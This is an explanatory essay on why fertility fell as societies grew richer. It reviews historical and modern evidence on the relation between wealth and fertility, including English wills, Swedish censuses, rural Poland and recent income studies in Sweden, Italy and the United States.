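# The demographic transition and the pursuit of wealth without more children

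## What is the puzzle about wealth and children?

The demographic transition is the shift of a population from high death and birth rates to low ones. It began in north-western Europe and has since reached nearly every part of the world. It is a puzzle for evolutionary biology because animals usually turn extra resources into extra offspring. A bird with a rich territory, for example, tends to fledge more chicks than one with a poor territory. But during the transition people became richer and healthier than their ancestors and then had fewer children. Some of the lowest birth rates ever recorded now come from wealthy places such as Taiwan, Singapore and South Korea.

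People in these societies still want wealth. They study for years, work long hours and compete for promotion and esteem, much as people did when such success brought larger families. The puzzle is therefore both why having more resources stopped leading to more children and why people still pursue those resources.

### The transition and its numbers

*Understanding variation in human fertility* (Sear, Lawson and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard model of the transition in four stages. In the first, birth and death rates are both high, and the population is small and stable. In the second, better healthcare and sanitation reduce deaths while births stay high, so the population grows. In the third, births fall too, which narrows the gap, but the population still grows quickly. In the fourth, both rates are low and growth levels off. Migration aside, a population's growth rate is its birth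 rate minus its death rate. A population with 40 births and 20 deaths a year per 1,000 people therefore grows by 2 per cent a year and doubles in about 35 years.

The model describes a pattern but does not explain it. Sear and colleagues note that "demographic transition theory" is not a causal theory, despite its name. Real populations also do not follow the model smoothly. Births in many rich countries surged for years after the Second World War and dropped sharply in the 1970s. Fertility fell faster than demographers expected in parts of Asia and Latin America, and the decline stalled in parts of sub-Saharan Africa.

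The usual yardstick is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through today's age-specific birth rates. Demographers take the births per woman at each age in a given year, *f(a)*, and add them up over the reproductive ages:

TFR = Σ *f(a)*, for *a* from 15 to 49

If one in twenty women at each age from 20 to 39 gives birth in a given year, and no women of other ages do, the total fertility rate is 20 × 0.05, or 1.0. This is the number of children a hypothetical woman would have if that year's birth rates applied throughout her life. When real women postpone births, the rate falls for some years even if each of them ends up with as many children as her mother had. Postponement is common. The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) reports a mean age at childbearing above 30 in two thirds of countries with low fertility, while no such country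 had a mean above 30 in 1994.

Replacement level is the fertility rate at which each generation produces another of roughly the same size. With low mortality and no migration, it is about 2.1 children per woman. Two children replace the parents, and the extra 0.1 makes up for the slight surplus of boys at birth and for girls who die before they can have children.

The United Nations' current *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world's fertility rate at 2.25, down from around 5 in the 1960s and 3.31 in 1990. More than two thirds of humanity now lives where the rate is below 2.1, and the UN projects that the world average will reach that level in 2050. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), judge that humanity is probably already below replacement as of 2026. According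 to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026), they expect world population to peak in 2056, about three decades before the UN's date. The two positions are closer than they look because the figure of 2.1 assumes low mortality. Where more girls die young, replacement takes more births, so a world average slightly above 2.1 can already be too low for replacement.

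Taiwan's fertility rate was already the lowest in the world, at 1.1 children per woman, when Sear and colleagues wrote in 2016. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that it fell from 0.885 in 2024 to 0.695 in 2025, the sharpest drop on record there. If that rate lasted, each generation would be about a third the size of the one before it. In South Korea, long the standard example of extreme low fertility, the rate is now rising. It reached 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, still less than half of replacement level, after 27 straight months of rising births, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). The statistics ministry credits more marriages, a larger population in their thirties and warmer attitudes to having children.

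### Fitness, and what people want

In biology, fitness is an individual's long-run genetic contribution to later generations. Researchers can't observe the long run, so they usually count children or grandchildren instead. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, list several ways this count can mislead. Having many children may lead to fewer descendants later if each child gets too little. In a growing population, the timing of a birth can matter more than having one more child. Natural selection also depends on relative fitness, which is an individual's fitness divided by the population average. If fitness is measured by number of children, a person with two children has a relative fitness of 1 where the average is two, but only one third where the average is six.

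Biologists also distinguish two kinds of explanation for behaviour. An ultimate explanation gives the reason selection favoured it, in terms of fitness. A proximate explanation gives the mechanism that produces it in a living individual, including whatever the individual feels and wants. An early study of the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, illustrates the difference. !Kung women carried small children and gathered food over long distances, and their births came far apart. The anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones tested the ultimate explanation that this spacing struck the best balance between bearing children and finding food, so that more of the children survived. The proximate explanation, as Sear and colleagues describe the model, is that the load drains the mother's energy reserves, and low reserves delay her next birth. This mechanism doesn't require her to calculate or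 care how many descendants she will have.

Hunger, sexual desire, tenderness towards infants and the wish for respect are common now because ancestors who had these drives left more descendants than those who lacked them, but a hungry person is trying to eat, not to have more descendants. Stulp and colleagues differ with evolutionary psychologists on other points, but they agree that no organism has a general mechanism for maximising fitness. People plan ahead, but they do not make decisions by looking five generations into the future. They have evolved narrower mechanisms that respond to particular cues in their surroundings.

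A herder who wants cattle and a good name may live in a society where cattle pay for marriages and feed children. His ambition then produces a large family whether or not he ever thinks about family size. An office worker with a salary and reliable contraception can pursue wealth and reputation just as hard and have no children. Biologists call it a mismatch when a trait that raised fitness in past environments no longer does. These examples show that the pursuit of wealth could be a mismatch, but we need evidence about actual families to tell whether this has happened, and how.

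### Vining's challenge

Human sociobiology studies social behaviour as a product of evolution. Its fundamental postulate, according to Daniel Vining's *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), is that individuals exploit favourable environments to increase their genetic representation in the next generation. Vining thought birth records refuted the field's theory, which many of its researchers in the 1980s expected the records to confirm. He called the postulate's failure among modern humans the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology.

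Vining's evidence was that, in contemporary urban societies, people with greater "endowment", his term for wealth, success and measured aptitudes, tended to have fewer children. He acknowledged a positive relation only among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, an unusual period of rising fertility that included the baby boom. Cohorts before and after showed the inverse pattern. Vining added that sociobiologists most often cited the exceptional cohorts in support of the postulate.

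The last part of his article was more contentious. Since the postulate failed for modern societies, he asked whether sociobiology should become an applied science there, measuring how fast and in which direction selection was changing the population, including its intelligence scores. He thought nearly all recent changes in human traits came from the environment rather than genes.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article with commentaries, including Euan Macphail's "Fertility, intelligence, and socioeconomic status: No cause for surprise or alarm" and John Hartung's "Proximate mechanisms and distal objectives". Hartung's title refers to the distinction behind the most durable reply, which is that evolution gave people particular desires but no desire for genetic representation, so a low birth rate among the successful does not count against the theory. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness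 and Adaptation*, argued more generally that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past and about how the trait is built, so the number of children its bearers have today does not settle whether it is one.

The reply protects the claim that striving for status is an adaptation, but it gives up the postulate Vining had attacked, because it no longer predicts that people in favourable circumstances will have more children. It can also be accepted too easily. Behavioural ecologists, who are on the other side of the dispute, study how behaviour affects survival and reproduction in a given setting. They answer that anyone who attributes low fertility to a mismatch between old drives and new surroundings is making a claim about present-day fitness, and needs data on present-day births to support it. Without such data, Stulp and colleagues argue, the idea that modern behaviour is maladaptive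 is an unsupported assumption. They also credit the anthropologist Paul Turke with a constructive version of the argument, in which researchers record where people do and do not behave in ways that raise fitness to work out which cues the underlying mechanisms respond to.

That is the stronger position, because Symons was right about what an adaptation is, but his point does not explain why the birth rate fell, among whom, or in response to what. Seven years after Vining's article, Hillard Kaplan, who had commented on it, still called the matter "an unsolved evolutionary puzzle" in a title.

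A year after his article, Vining answered a further commentary in *Relative fitness is enough* (1987). The title suits his evidence, which compares people within the same population. If the rich have fewer children than the poor, they contribute relatively fewer genes to the next generation, whether the average family has two children or eight. But such a comparison cannot show a change in family size that affects rich and poor alike.

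### What "decoupling" can mean

Writers often say that wealth and reproduction have "decoupled." They may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that richer countries have fewer children per woman than poorer ones. This still holds as a broad pattern, but it is weakening at the low end. The countries with 4 or more children per woman are in sub-Saharan Africa, except for Afghanistan, Sudan and Yemen. Those below 2.1 now come from every income group and include India and Brazil. The UN's list of countries below 1.0 in 2024 included China and Ukraine as well as Singapore and South Korea. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to 236 countries since 1950, separating a component of fertility common to all of them from each country's own trend. The common component peaked in 1978, while 219 of the national trends point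 downwards and none is levelling off. Most of the drop has happened outside rich countries, and women with little money or schooling account for much of it, so a country evidently does not have to become rich before its families become small.

Another claim is that the rich have fewer children than poorer people in the same society. Vining made this claim, which is about the wealth–fertility gradient, or how the number of children changes with income, wealth or status within a single population. Sear and colleagues report that the gradient is positive for both men and women in many high-fertility societies. In modern societies its direction has varied with time and place, and in some recent data the rich again have more children.

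The remaining claim is that nearly everyone in a modern society, rich or poor, has fewer children than they could raise to adulthood. Measuring this gap, the fertility shortfall, requires an estimate of how many children a household could support, but the outer limits are known. Among the Hutterites, a North American religious sect, married women in the early twentieth century averaged almost 11 children. The mean was 6.1 across 70 populations that did not deliberately limit births and 2.6 across 70 that did. Modern parents are richer than most people in the populations that did not limit births, and they lose far fewer children to disease.

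Many parents would say they cannot afford a third child, usually meaning that they could not give the child the housing, schooling and attention they think a child should have. That constraint is real and may be a large part of the explanation, but it is a different standard from survival to adulthood. The gap between the number of children people could raise and the number they have also differs from the gap between the number they want and the number they have. Women in low-fertility countries do tend to say they would like more children than they end up with. But couples who want two children and have two may still have far fewer than they could feed, house and bring up.

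A made-up example shows how the three claims come apart. Each figure is an average per couple.

| Society | Group | Children raised | Children they could raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decline | Poorer half | 3 | 3 |
| Before the decline | Richer half | 5 | 5 |
| After the decline | Poorer half | 1.5 | 6 |
| After the decline | Richer half | 2 | 10 |

After the decline, the society is richer and has fewer children, as expected. Within it, the rich still have more children than the poor. But the richer couples raise two children when they could raise ten, a shortfall of eight, compared with four and a half for the poorer couples. Someone who looked only at how the number of children rises with wealth would miss these shortfalls and conclude that resources still turn into offspring and that nothing needs explaining.

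The shortfall can therefore persist where the negative gradient has disappeared. An explanation that covers only why the rich have fewer children than the poor no longer applies once the rich have more, but it would still be unexplained why a couple who could support ten children stop at two. The shortfall alone does not prove that small families reduce fitness, because a few well-provided children might in principle leave more descendants than many poor ones.

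## When did the rich stop having more children than the poor?

In England, rich men had more surviving children than poor men for centuries. They lost that lead among couples who married after about 1780, and fell behind the poor only around 1900. In Sweden, the elite already had the smallest families when the national birth rate began to fall around 1880. In parts of rural Poland, wealthier people still had more children in 2010.

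To work out when this changed, historians need records of the same people's wealth and children. Wills cover both, while English parish registers list baptisms but contain little about what the parents owned.

### English wills before 1780

Clark and Hamilton (2006), in *Survival of the Richest*, studied English wills from 1585 to 1638. They estimated each man's wealth from his bequests and counted the children alive to inherit. The richest of these men left twice as many children as the poorest.

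Clark's draft book chapter *Malthus and Darwin* has figures from 2,731 wills of the same period. Men with less than £25 to leave typically had fewer than two surviving children, while men with £1,000 or more had over four. A man needed about 2.07 living children at his death for two of them to reach sixteen, so the poorest men who left wills were not replacing themselves. The economy had few new places at the top, so many children of the rich ended up with lower social status than their fathers.

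Clark checked in two ways whether poor men left children out of their wills because they had nothing to give them. First, he compared the numbers of sons and daughters. Daughters were the most likely to be left out, since many had already received their share as a dowry, but the wills name 1.04 sons for every daughter, close to the 1.03 he expected from death rates. Second, he reasoned that a poor man might omit some of his children but was unlikely to omit all of them. When he looked only at whether a man named any child, or any son, the link with wealth was just as strong.

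The pattern did not extend to the top of society. Dukes and their families barely replaced themselves between 1480 and 1679, and failed to do so in the following fifty years. Many of them died young in wars. De La Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf find that English elites in general married less and were more often childless, so the middle classes had the most surviving children. Part of the disagreement is probably about who counts as rich. Most of the men in the will samples were farmers, smallholders and craftsmen, so a wealthy man among them could be an untitled farmer. The safest reading is that property brought more surviving children among English commoners, but high rank did not reliably do so.

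### The lead disappears, and later reverses

Clark and Cummins (2015), in *Malthus to Modernity*, extended the method to 14,865 wills of men who died between 1500 and 1914, mostly in Surrey, Essex and Suffolk. Among men who married before 1780, the richest tenth had 4.2 surviving children on average and the poorest tenth had 2.4. Among those who married in the following century, the average was about 3.2 at every level of wealth. The fall among the rich offset the rise among the poor, so neither change is visible in national birth figures.

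Clark and Cummins also compared the richest and poorest thirds of testators in twenty-year periods, allowing for whether they lived in London, in a town or on a farm. The regression coefficient for 1740–59, for example, is 0.380, which means that the richest third had 46 per cent more children than the poorest (*e*^0.380 ≈ 1.46).

| Years of marriage | Surviving children of the richest third, compared with the poorest third |
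|---|---|
| 1700–19 | 38% more |
| 1720–39 | 54% more |
| 1740–59 | 46% more |
| 1760–79 | 19% more |
| 1780–99 | 7% more |
| 1800–19 | 1% fewer |
| 1820–39 | 3% fewer |
| 1840–59 | 5% more |
| 1860–79 | 8% more |

None of the differences from 1780 onwards is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The date of the reversal depends on whether one counts births or surviving children. Clark and Cummins matched some of the men to parish registers and estimated that births per marriage fell from about 5.8 before 1780 to 4.2 afterwards in the richest third, but rose from 4.2 to 4.7 in the poorest third. After 1780, the rich therefore had fewer births than the poor but about as many surviving children, because fewer of their children died. The size of the gap in births is uncertain because the samples are small, with only 51 fathers in the poorest third after 1780.

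The wills have another weakness. In some early decades more than 40 per cent of men who died left a will that still exists, but by 1861 only 12 per cent did, and few of those were poor. Clark and Cummins therefore traced 47 men who died in 1862 with a will and 48 who died that year without one. The men with wills had far higher status on average, but both groups had almost the same number of children per married man in the censuses, 2.45 and 2.49. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the finding that wealth no longer made a difference to family size by then.

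The evidence that the rich later had fewer surviving children than the poor comes from sources other than the wills. In an earlier version of the paper, Clark and Cummins (2010) cite a report on the 1911 census, which covered marriages from 1851 onwards. Couples who married between 1851 and 1871 had similar numbers of surviving children whatever their class. By 1880–1910, the poor had, if anything, slightly more than the rich. The 2015 version dates this reversal to about 120 years after the first change. For roughly a century, therefore, wealth made little difference to the number of surviving children in England.

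The speed and timing of the first change rule out some causes. Literacy and town life had been spreading gradually since the sixteenth century, but the rich reduced the size of their families within about forty years. Thomas Malthus's essay on the dangers of population growth appeared in 1798, when the decline was well under way.

Lower child mortality is a more plausible explanation, but the evidence counts against it. If rich couples had once had extra children in case an heir died, they could have stopped as more children survived, and they should still have left heirs about as often as before. Instead, the share of married men in the richest tenth who died without a surviving child rose from 12 to 20 per cent. Clark and Cummins leave the cause open.

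### France and Sweden

France followed a different timetable from England. Cummins collected similar records from four French villages for men who died between 1810 and 1870. The rich had more children than the poor in the villages where families were still large, but where fertility was falling, the rich were the first to limit their families. In those villages, they already had far fewer children than the poor in the first half of the nineteenth century, when wealth made no difference to family size in England.

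Sweden's birth rate fell between 1880 and 1930, from a long-standing level of four to five children per woman. In *Social class and net fertility before, during, and after the demographic transition*, Dribe and Scalone (2014) studied the first part of this decline using the full censuses of 1880, 1890 and 1900, with around 600,000 married women in each. Because the censuses did not record births, Dribe and Scalone counted the children under five living with each woman. They assigned each family a class based on the husband's occupation.

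Fertility fell first among the elite, and within two decades among the middle classes, before it fell much in most of the population. In 1880 the wives of higher professionals and managers, an elite of about 3 per cent of couples, had an average of 0.78 young children, compared with 0.91 for wives of lower professionals and managers and 0.96 for wives of skilled workers. By 1900 these averages had fallen to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.92 respectively, while the average for farmers' wives had barely changed.

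Some of this gap came from differences between places. When Dribe and Scalone compared women within the same parish and allowed for age and other household characteristics, most workers and farmers still had more young children than the upper and middle classes, but only by about 10 per cent.

Dribe and Scalone found no sign of a reproductive advantage for the elite just before the fertility decline. Even in counties where couples did not yet appear to be stopping deliberately after a certain number of children, the elite had relatively few. An earlier advantage could have disappeared before 1880, as it had in England. Dribe and Scalone couldn't test this because their censuses don't go back far enough, but they cite parish-level research from Scania, in southern Sweden, suggesting it may have happened.

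The elite had risen from their low position by the 1960 and 1970 censuses. After the same adjustments, farmers had the most young children and the elite came second, ahead of the middle classes and manual workers. Dribe and Scalone also cite a study of Stockholm in the 1930s that found larger families among married couples of higher status. Stockholm may have been unusual, but these results overlap with the period that Vining treated as an exception. Researchers can use population registers to follow the relation between status and fertility further, among people born after 1940.

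### What happens when studies are pooled

England, France and Sweden differ so much that a single country is a poor guide to the general pattern. In *From large, wealthy families to childless success?*, Scheidel, Skirbekk and Kohler combined more than 300 samples from different societies. They found that high-status people had about 17 per cent more children than low-status people before the transition and about 30 per cent fewer after it.

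These averages mix occupation, education and wealth, which is a problem if the three have different effects. Skirbekk separated them in *Fertility trends by social status* (2008), using a dataset that covered several centuries and many parts of the world and was several times larger than any before it. As fertility declined, people with high income, wealth or occupational class went from having more children than others to having the same number or fewer. But more educated people had fewer children throughout the period for which Skirbekk could observe the relation between education and fertility, which began early in the twentieth century.

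"Reversal" is too strong a word for the general pattern, because in some populations the rich stopped having more children than the poor but did not start having fewer. Comparisons of old and new studies can also mislead, because a historian of the seventeenth century is likely to measure status by land or property, and a sociologist of the twentieth by schooling. If both results go into one series, the relationship between status and number of children can switch from positive to negative because the measure changed.

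### Wealth and status in rural Poland

The best way around this problem is to measure old and new forms of status in the same people while the transition is still under way. Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2015) did this in *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality*, which covers 21 villages and one town in rural Poland. In 2009 and 2010 they collected data on 1,995 women aged 18 to 91, and they included 1,972 of them in the main analysis. Wage work was quickly replacing the peasant farming that had supported the area for centuries. About two thirds of the women lived in households that still did some farming, but only about 4 per cent of households relied on farming alone. The women had 3.81 children on average, far above the Polish norm.

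Colleran and colleagues built two measures of wealth and two of status. Farming wealth covered land, cattle and machinery, while non-farming wealth covered income, house size, and possessions such as a car or computer. They treated both kinds of wealth as resources, and status as access to resources. Of the two status measures, educational capital combined a woman's schooling with her parents' schooling and work, and market integration summarised the jobs held by members of her household.

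They then compared each woman with the average in her community, allowing for her age, whether she farmed and whether she had lost a young child. The table gives the estimated change in births for a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure, so the four can be compared.

| Measure | Change in births, overall | Range across the 22 communities |
|---|---|---|
| Educational capital | 7% fewer | 20% fewer to 13% more |
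| Market integration | 5% fewer | 8% fewer to 2% fewer |
| Non-farming wealth | 3% more | 5% fewer to 11% more |
| Farming wealth | 5% more | 1% more to 8% more |

The percentages compound over the full range of each measure, so women with the most educational capital had about 35 per cent fewer predicted births than women with the least, and women with the most farming wealth had about 65 per cent more than women with the least. The figure for non-farming wealth is the least certain, because its overall effect was no longer clearly different from zero once Colleran and colleagues let the relation vary between communities.

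The effect of non-farming wealth on family size also depended on a woman's education. Wealthier women had more children if they had little educational capital, as in England before 1780, but fewer if they had a lot. This contrast tended to be strongest where people could still make a living from farming.

Colleran and colleagues found that the quarter of women in their Polish study with the most educational capital stopped having children sooner than the others, but did not have their first child significantly later. The study therefore does not support the idea that educated women delayed having children in order to study or save. These women were also not significantly richer, which counts against the idea that they were giving up births to become rich, at least in the possessions and income that the study measured. Clark and Cummins think that stopping earlier also explains part of the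 decline in births among rich English couples after 1780, although their evidence is weaker.

In communities where non-farming wealth was more evenly spread, women had fewer children on average and family sizes varied less. More equal market integration was also associated with lower fertility, but more equal educational capital was not. Colleran and colleagues suggest that a transition first splits a population into groups with different family sizes, which widens wealth gaps, and that these gaps narrow again as everyone adopts small families. The study observed its 22 communities only once, so the correlations can't show which change came first.

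The Polish results make it doubtful that every transition contains a moment when "the effect of wealth" on births changes sign. Suppose that extra wealth raises births by 6 per cent among women with little schooling and lowers them by 6 per cent among women with a lot. If one woman in ten is highly schooled, extra wealth raises births by an average of 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 6 = 4.8 per cent. If nine in ten are, it lowers them by an average of 4.8 per cent. The average effect changes sign even though the effect within each group stays the same. Colleran and colleagues did not follow their communities through time, so they have not shown that this happened. But a historian who saw only the two averages could easily mistake a spread of schooling for a change in how people use their wealth.

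### Country averages and the timing of contraception

Figures for whole countries can't reveal such shifts, though they do help to date the general fall in births. Itao (2026), in *Two universal pathways in demographic transition*, compared birth rates and life expectancy in 237 countries and territories between 1800 and 2020. Most of the declines followed one of two curves or moved between them. With λ for yearly births per 1,000 people and e₀ for life expectancy at birth, the curves are:

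λ × e₀ ≈ 1,300

λ × exp(e₀/17) ≈ 1,316

In a population of constant size, the birth rate times life expectancy (λ × e₀) equals 1,000, because births each year just replace deaths. The value of 1,300 means steady growth of roughly 1 per cent a year. On this first curve, a rise in life expectancy from 60 to 80 years takes the birth rate from about 22 to 16. On the second curve, the same rise takes it from about 39 to 12. The first curve fits most of the data before 1950, and the second fits most of the data since. Western European countries generally moved from the first curve to the second, while most countries in Africa, South America and South Asia have followed only the second.

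Itao had no data on rich and poor people within each country, so the curves cannot show when the relationship between wealth and fertility changed. Even a large change might not appear in them. In England, the rich stopped having more children than the poor while the national population was growing faster than ever.

The contraceptive pill cannot have started the fall in births in Sweden or among the richest English couples. It came into use in the 1960s, thirty years after Sweden's great decline had ended and nearly two centuries after the richest English couples had cut their births. These dates are evidence against the popular explanation that people kept their old desires but modern contraception separated sex from reproduction.

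Rubber condoms and diaphragms, which were available in the later nineteenth century, might have helped some Swedish couples limit births after 1880, but they came too late for English couples who married in the 1780s. Withdrawal and abstinence need no technology. According to Dribe and Scalone, many historians believe that people knew how to limit births long before national fertility fell, and used that knowledge to space their children or avoid births in hard times. The change was in how many couples wanted to stop having children early, perhaps partly because they copied families of higher status.

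Better contraceptives could still matter once couples wanted fewer children. They prevent accidental births, and economists have linked the pill to longer education and different careers for women. Dribe and Scalone suggest that workers in the 1960s might have had more children than the middle classes partly because they adopted the most effective contraceptives later. Even so, the average number of young children per married woman in Sweden rose slightly in the decade the pill arrived, from 0.35 in 1960 to 0.37 in 1970.

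## Do richer people have fewer children today?

In Sweden, men with high lifetime incomes have more children than men with low ones, and the same is broadly true of women born since about 1960. In the United States, men with higher incomes also tend to have more children, but women with higher incomes tend to have fewer. The answer can also change if "rich" means having savings and property instead of a good salary.

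The pattern Vining described, in which more successful people had smaller families, therefore doesn't describe most men in these countries well today. It fits American women better, but partly because having children lowers a mother's pay.

### Lifetime income in Sweden

A single year's income is a poor measure of how rich someone is over a lifetime, especially if that person is a student or a parent on leave. Kolk (2022), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, instead added up yearly incomes from Swedish tax records covering 1968 to 2012. He followed people born between 1940 and 1970 from age 20 to age 60, or to the age they had reached in 2012. For those born in 1940, the records start at age 28. He included everyone born in Sweden who survived to the end of the period and never migrated.

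Kolk used two measures of income. Disposable income is what a person has after tax, including benefits such as child allowances and parental leave pay. Earnings are pay from work before tax, without those benefits.

Among men, the number of children rises with disposable income in every cohort. Men with the lowest total incomes averaged fewer than 1.5 children by age 50, while those in the higher income groups averaged well over 2. Men with the very highest incomes averaged about 2.5, except those born in 1940, who averaged about 3.5. These top figures are less certain because few men had incomes that high.

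Among women, the income level at which people had the most children rose over time. Of the women born in 1940, those with very low disposable incomes had the most children. For those born in 1950, the number of children peaked at a total income of about 2 million kronor by age 50, still below the median for women, and the 5 per cent or so with little or no income had the fewest children. For those born in 1960, the peak had moved to 5 or 6 million kronor, slightly above the median. Women in this group with higher incomes had somewhat fewer children than those at the peak, but more than the average woman.

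According to Stockholm University's *Swedes with high incomes have more children*, many of the older women with very low incomes were housewives, and some had well-paid husbands. Their own incomes are therefore a poor measure of what their families could afford. Later generations of women contributed more to the household budget, and subsidised childcare and paid leave made it easier to combine a job with children.

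Benefits also account for some of the change. Sweden normally pays child allowances to the mother, so her disposable income rises when she has a child. Kolk's *Income and fertility*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that if income means pay from work alone, the gradient among women turns positive only for the youngest, born around 1970. Even by this measure, women born in 1970 who had two children by age 42 had earned more than childless women of the same age, despite spending more than two years out of work on average.

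The link between occupational class and fertility changed in a similar way, at least for the first two children. *Social class and fertility* (Dribe and Smith, 2020) followed a regional population in southern Sweden from 1922 to 2015. Before 1970, men in higher classes became parents at higher rates than other men, while women in higher classes did so at lower rates than other women. After 1990, both men and women in higher classes had higher rates of first births. Higher class was also associated with higher rates of second births but lower rates of third and later births.

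### First births in Tuscany

Combining work and children is unusually easy in Sweden, so findings from there might not apply elsewhere. Italy has weaker family policies, lower female employment and more traditional expectations of wives. If high incomes discourage women from having children because they lose more pay when they take time off work, the effect should be visible in Italy.

Gil-Hernández, Vignoli and colleagues (2026), in *Positive effects of his and her income on first births*, studied the link between income and first births using tax records from Tuscany, a region close to the Italian average in income and women's employment. Their data cover 2003 to 2022 and contain about 8 million person-years (a person-year is one person observed for one year). They estimated the chance that a childless person would have a child in a given year, using income from two years earlier so that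 a drop in pay around the birth would not distort the result.

Higher income raised that chance for both men and women, and the rise was slightly steeper for women. Gil-Hernández and colleagues also divided husbands and wives into thirds by income and compared the combinations. Couples with both spouses in the lowest third had a 12 per cent chance of a first child each year, compared with 19 per cent for couples with both in the highest third. Most other couples were at about 15 per cent, and it made little difference whether the husband or the wife earned more.

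These percentages mainly describe how soon couples have a first child, and a large difference in timing can leave a much smaller difference in how many eventually become parents. If the yearly chances stayed the same for childless couples, 47 per cent of the poorest and 65 per cent of the richest would be parents after five years, and 85 and 96 per cent after fifteen. Real chances fall with age, so couples who start late may never have a child. Gil-Hernández and colleagues found that people with higher average incomes were still more likely to have a first child at some time in the period.

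The study covers only first births, so it cannot show whether richer Tuscans end up with larger families. Its tax records also did not link unmarried partners to each other. Gil-Hernández and colleagues separately analysed people who never married during the period, without knowing which of them had a partner, and again found that first births became more likely as income rose.

### Income and savings in the United States

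In American studies, the result is different for women. In *Whose Money?*, the sociologist Rosemary Hopcroft analysed data on 56,725 people from a 2021 government survey, adjusting for age, race and ethnicity. Men with higher personal incomes were more likely to have married and to have children, and they had more children on average. The opposite was true of women on all three measures. Hopcroft had found much the same in the 2014 round.

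In another analysis of the 2014 data, Hopcroft (2022) looked at husbands' and wives' incomes together. Higher income for the husband was associated with more children, and higher income for the wife with fewer. The result for wives is the opposite of the Tuscan one, but the two studies measured income at different times. Hopcroft compared people's current incomes with the number of children they already had. She acknowledges that women with more children are less likely to have jobs, and that fathers of larger families may work more.

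Stulp, Sear and colleagues (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II*, looked more closely at the order of events. They used the NLSY79, a survey that since 1979 has repeatedly asked a group of Americans born between 1957 and 1964 about their incomes and possessions. They measured wealth both as income, which was money from work, and as net worth, which was the value of everything a person owned minus debts. The two can differ, since a young doctor with a large student loan can have a high income and a negative net worth.

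The table shows, for people aged 45 or over, how each person's median income and median net worth over the years related to their number of surviving children. Stulp and colleagues controlled for other influences, such as education, religion and number of siblings, and analysed the survey's three ethnic categories separately.

| Group | People with higher incomes had | People with higher net worth had |
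|---|---|---|
| White women | Fewer children | More children |
| Black women | Fewer children | No clear difference |
| Hispanic women | Fewer children | No clear difference |
| White men | More children | No clear difference |
| Black men | Fewer children | More children |
| Hispanic men | More children | No clear difference |

Among white women, those with higher incomes had fewer children, but those with higher net worth had more. If wealth itself put women off having children, women with higher net worth should have had fewer too.

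Stulp and colleagues next looked at income and net worth in the years before each birth. White women with low income in the previous year were more likely to have a child, but income from two or three years earlier mostly made no difference. Higher income three years earlier was even associated with a greater chance of a first birth. Income was probably low in the year before a birth because women were already working less during pregnancy or had taken leave, which is often unpaid in the United States. If so, much of the negative relation would exist because having children lowers women's income, rather than because richer women choose to have fewer children.

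This explanation is less complete for the other groups. Black and Hispanic women with higher incomes were more likely to become mothers two years later, but less likely to have a third child. The negative relation between women's income and number of children probably has more than one cause. Still, the fact that a high-earning American woman has few children is weak evidence that her income led her to have fewer.

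### Men with low incomes and no children

Richer men have more children than poorer men mostly because fewer of them are childless. Kolk found that childless Swedish men had much lower lifetime incomes than fathers. Men with two or three children had the highest incomes, while men with five had slightly lower incomes, though still far higher than those of childless men. Hopcroft reports that earlier studies of the United States also attributed the higher fertility of richer men mainly to childlessness among men with low incomes.

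An invented example shows how much difference childlessness can make. Suppose that fathers have 2.2 children on average, whatever their income, but that 35 per cent of poor men and 10 per cent of rich men have none. Poor men then average 0.65 × 2.2 = 1.43 children, and rich men average 0.90 × 2.2 = 1.98. Rich men have over half a child more on average, even though rich and poor fathers have families of the same average size.

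Marriage is part of the explanation. The Institute for Family Studies' *More Babies for the Rich* describes a study by Martin Fieder and Susanne Huber, who used US census data on whether men aged 46 to 55 had ever married. Income accounted for 2.5 per cent of the variation among men born between 1890 and 1910, but around 20 per cent among men born in 1973. Hopcroft also found that divorced men with high incomes were much more likely to remarry than those with low incomes, which gives them another chance to have children.

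Income may help a man find a partner, or the qualities that help him keep a job may also help him keep a relationship. Men may also work harder once they become fathers. In any case, a study that includes only married couples will miss many childless men. This is one reason to be careful when comparing modern figures for all men with those of Dribe and Scalone, who used Swedish censuses to count young children living with married women.

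### How measurement can change the answer

Studies can also disagree because they group people differently. In the invented population below, people with higher incomes have more children within both group A and group B, but group B has larger families and lower incomes than group A.

| | Lower income: people | Lower income: average children | Higher income: people | Higher income: average children |
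|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 1.6 | 400 | 2.0 |
| Group B | 400 | 2.6 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Everyone | 500 | 2.4 | 500 | 2.2 |

People with lower incomes average (100 × 1.6 + 400 × 2.6) ÷ 500 = 2.4 children, and people with higher incomes average (400 × 2.0 + 100 × 3.0) ÷ 500 = 2.2. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, because people with higher incomes average 0.4 more children within each group but 0.2 fewer in the population as a whole.

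The NLSY79 contains a real example. White Americans in the survey had the highest incomes and net worth and the fewest children, but among white men, those with higher incomes had more children. A similar problem can arise with recent immigrants, who often have larger families and lower incomes than people born in the country. Kolk avoided this by studying only people born in Sweden, so his results do not describe everyone who lives there.

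Each way of counting is useful for a different question. Vining wanted to know whether the rich or the poor contribute more children to the next generation, which requires the figure for everyone. But that figure can't show whether people with more money use it to have more children, and comparing people who are otherwise alike is a better way to find out.

The NLSY79's ready-made measure of household income adds up the incomes of people related by blood or marriage who live together, so it can include a brother's wages but leave out those of a live-in unmarried partner. Stulp and colleagues instead used each person's own income, which leaves out any partner's income.

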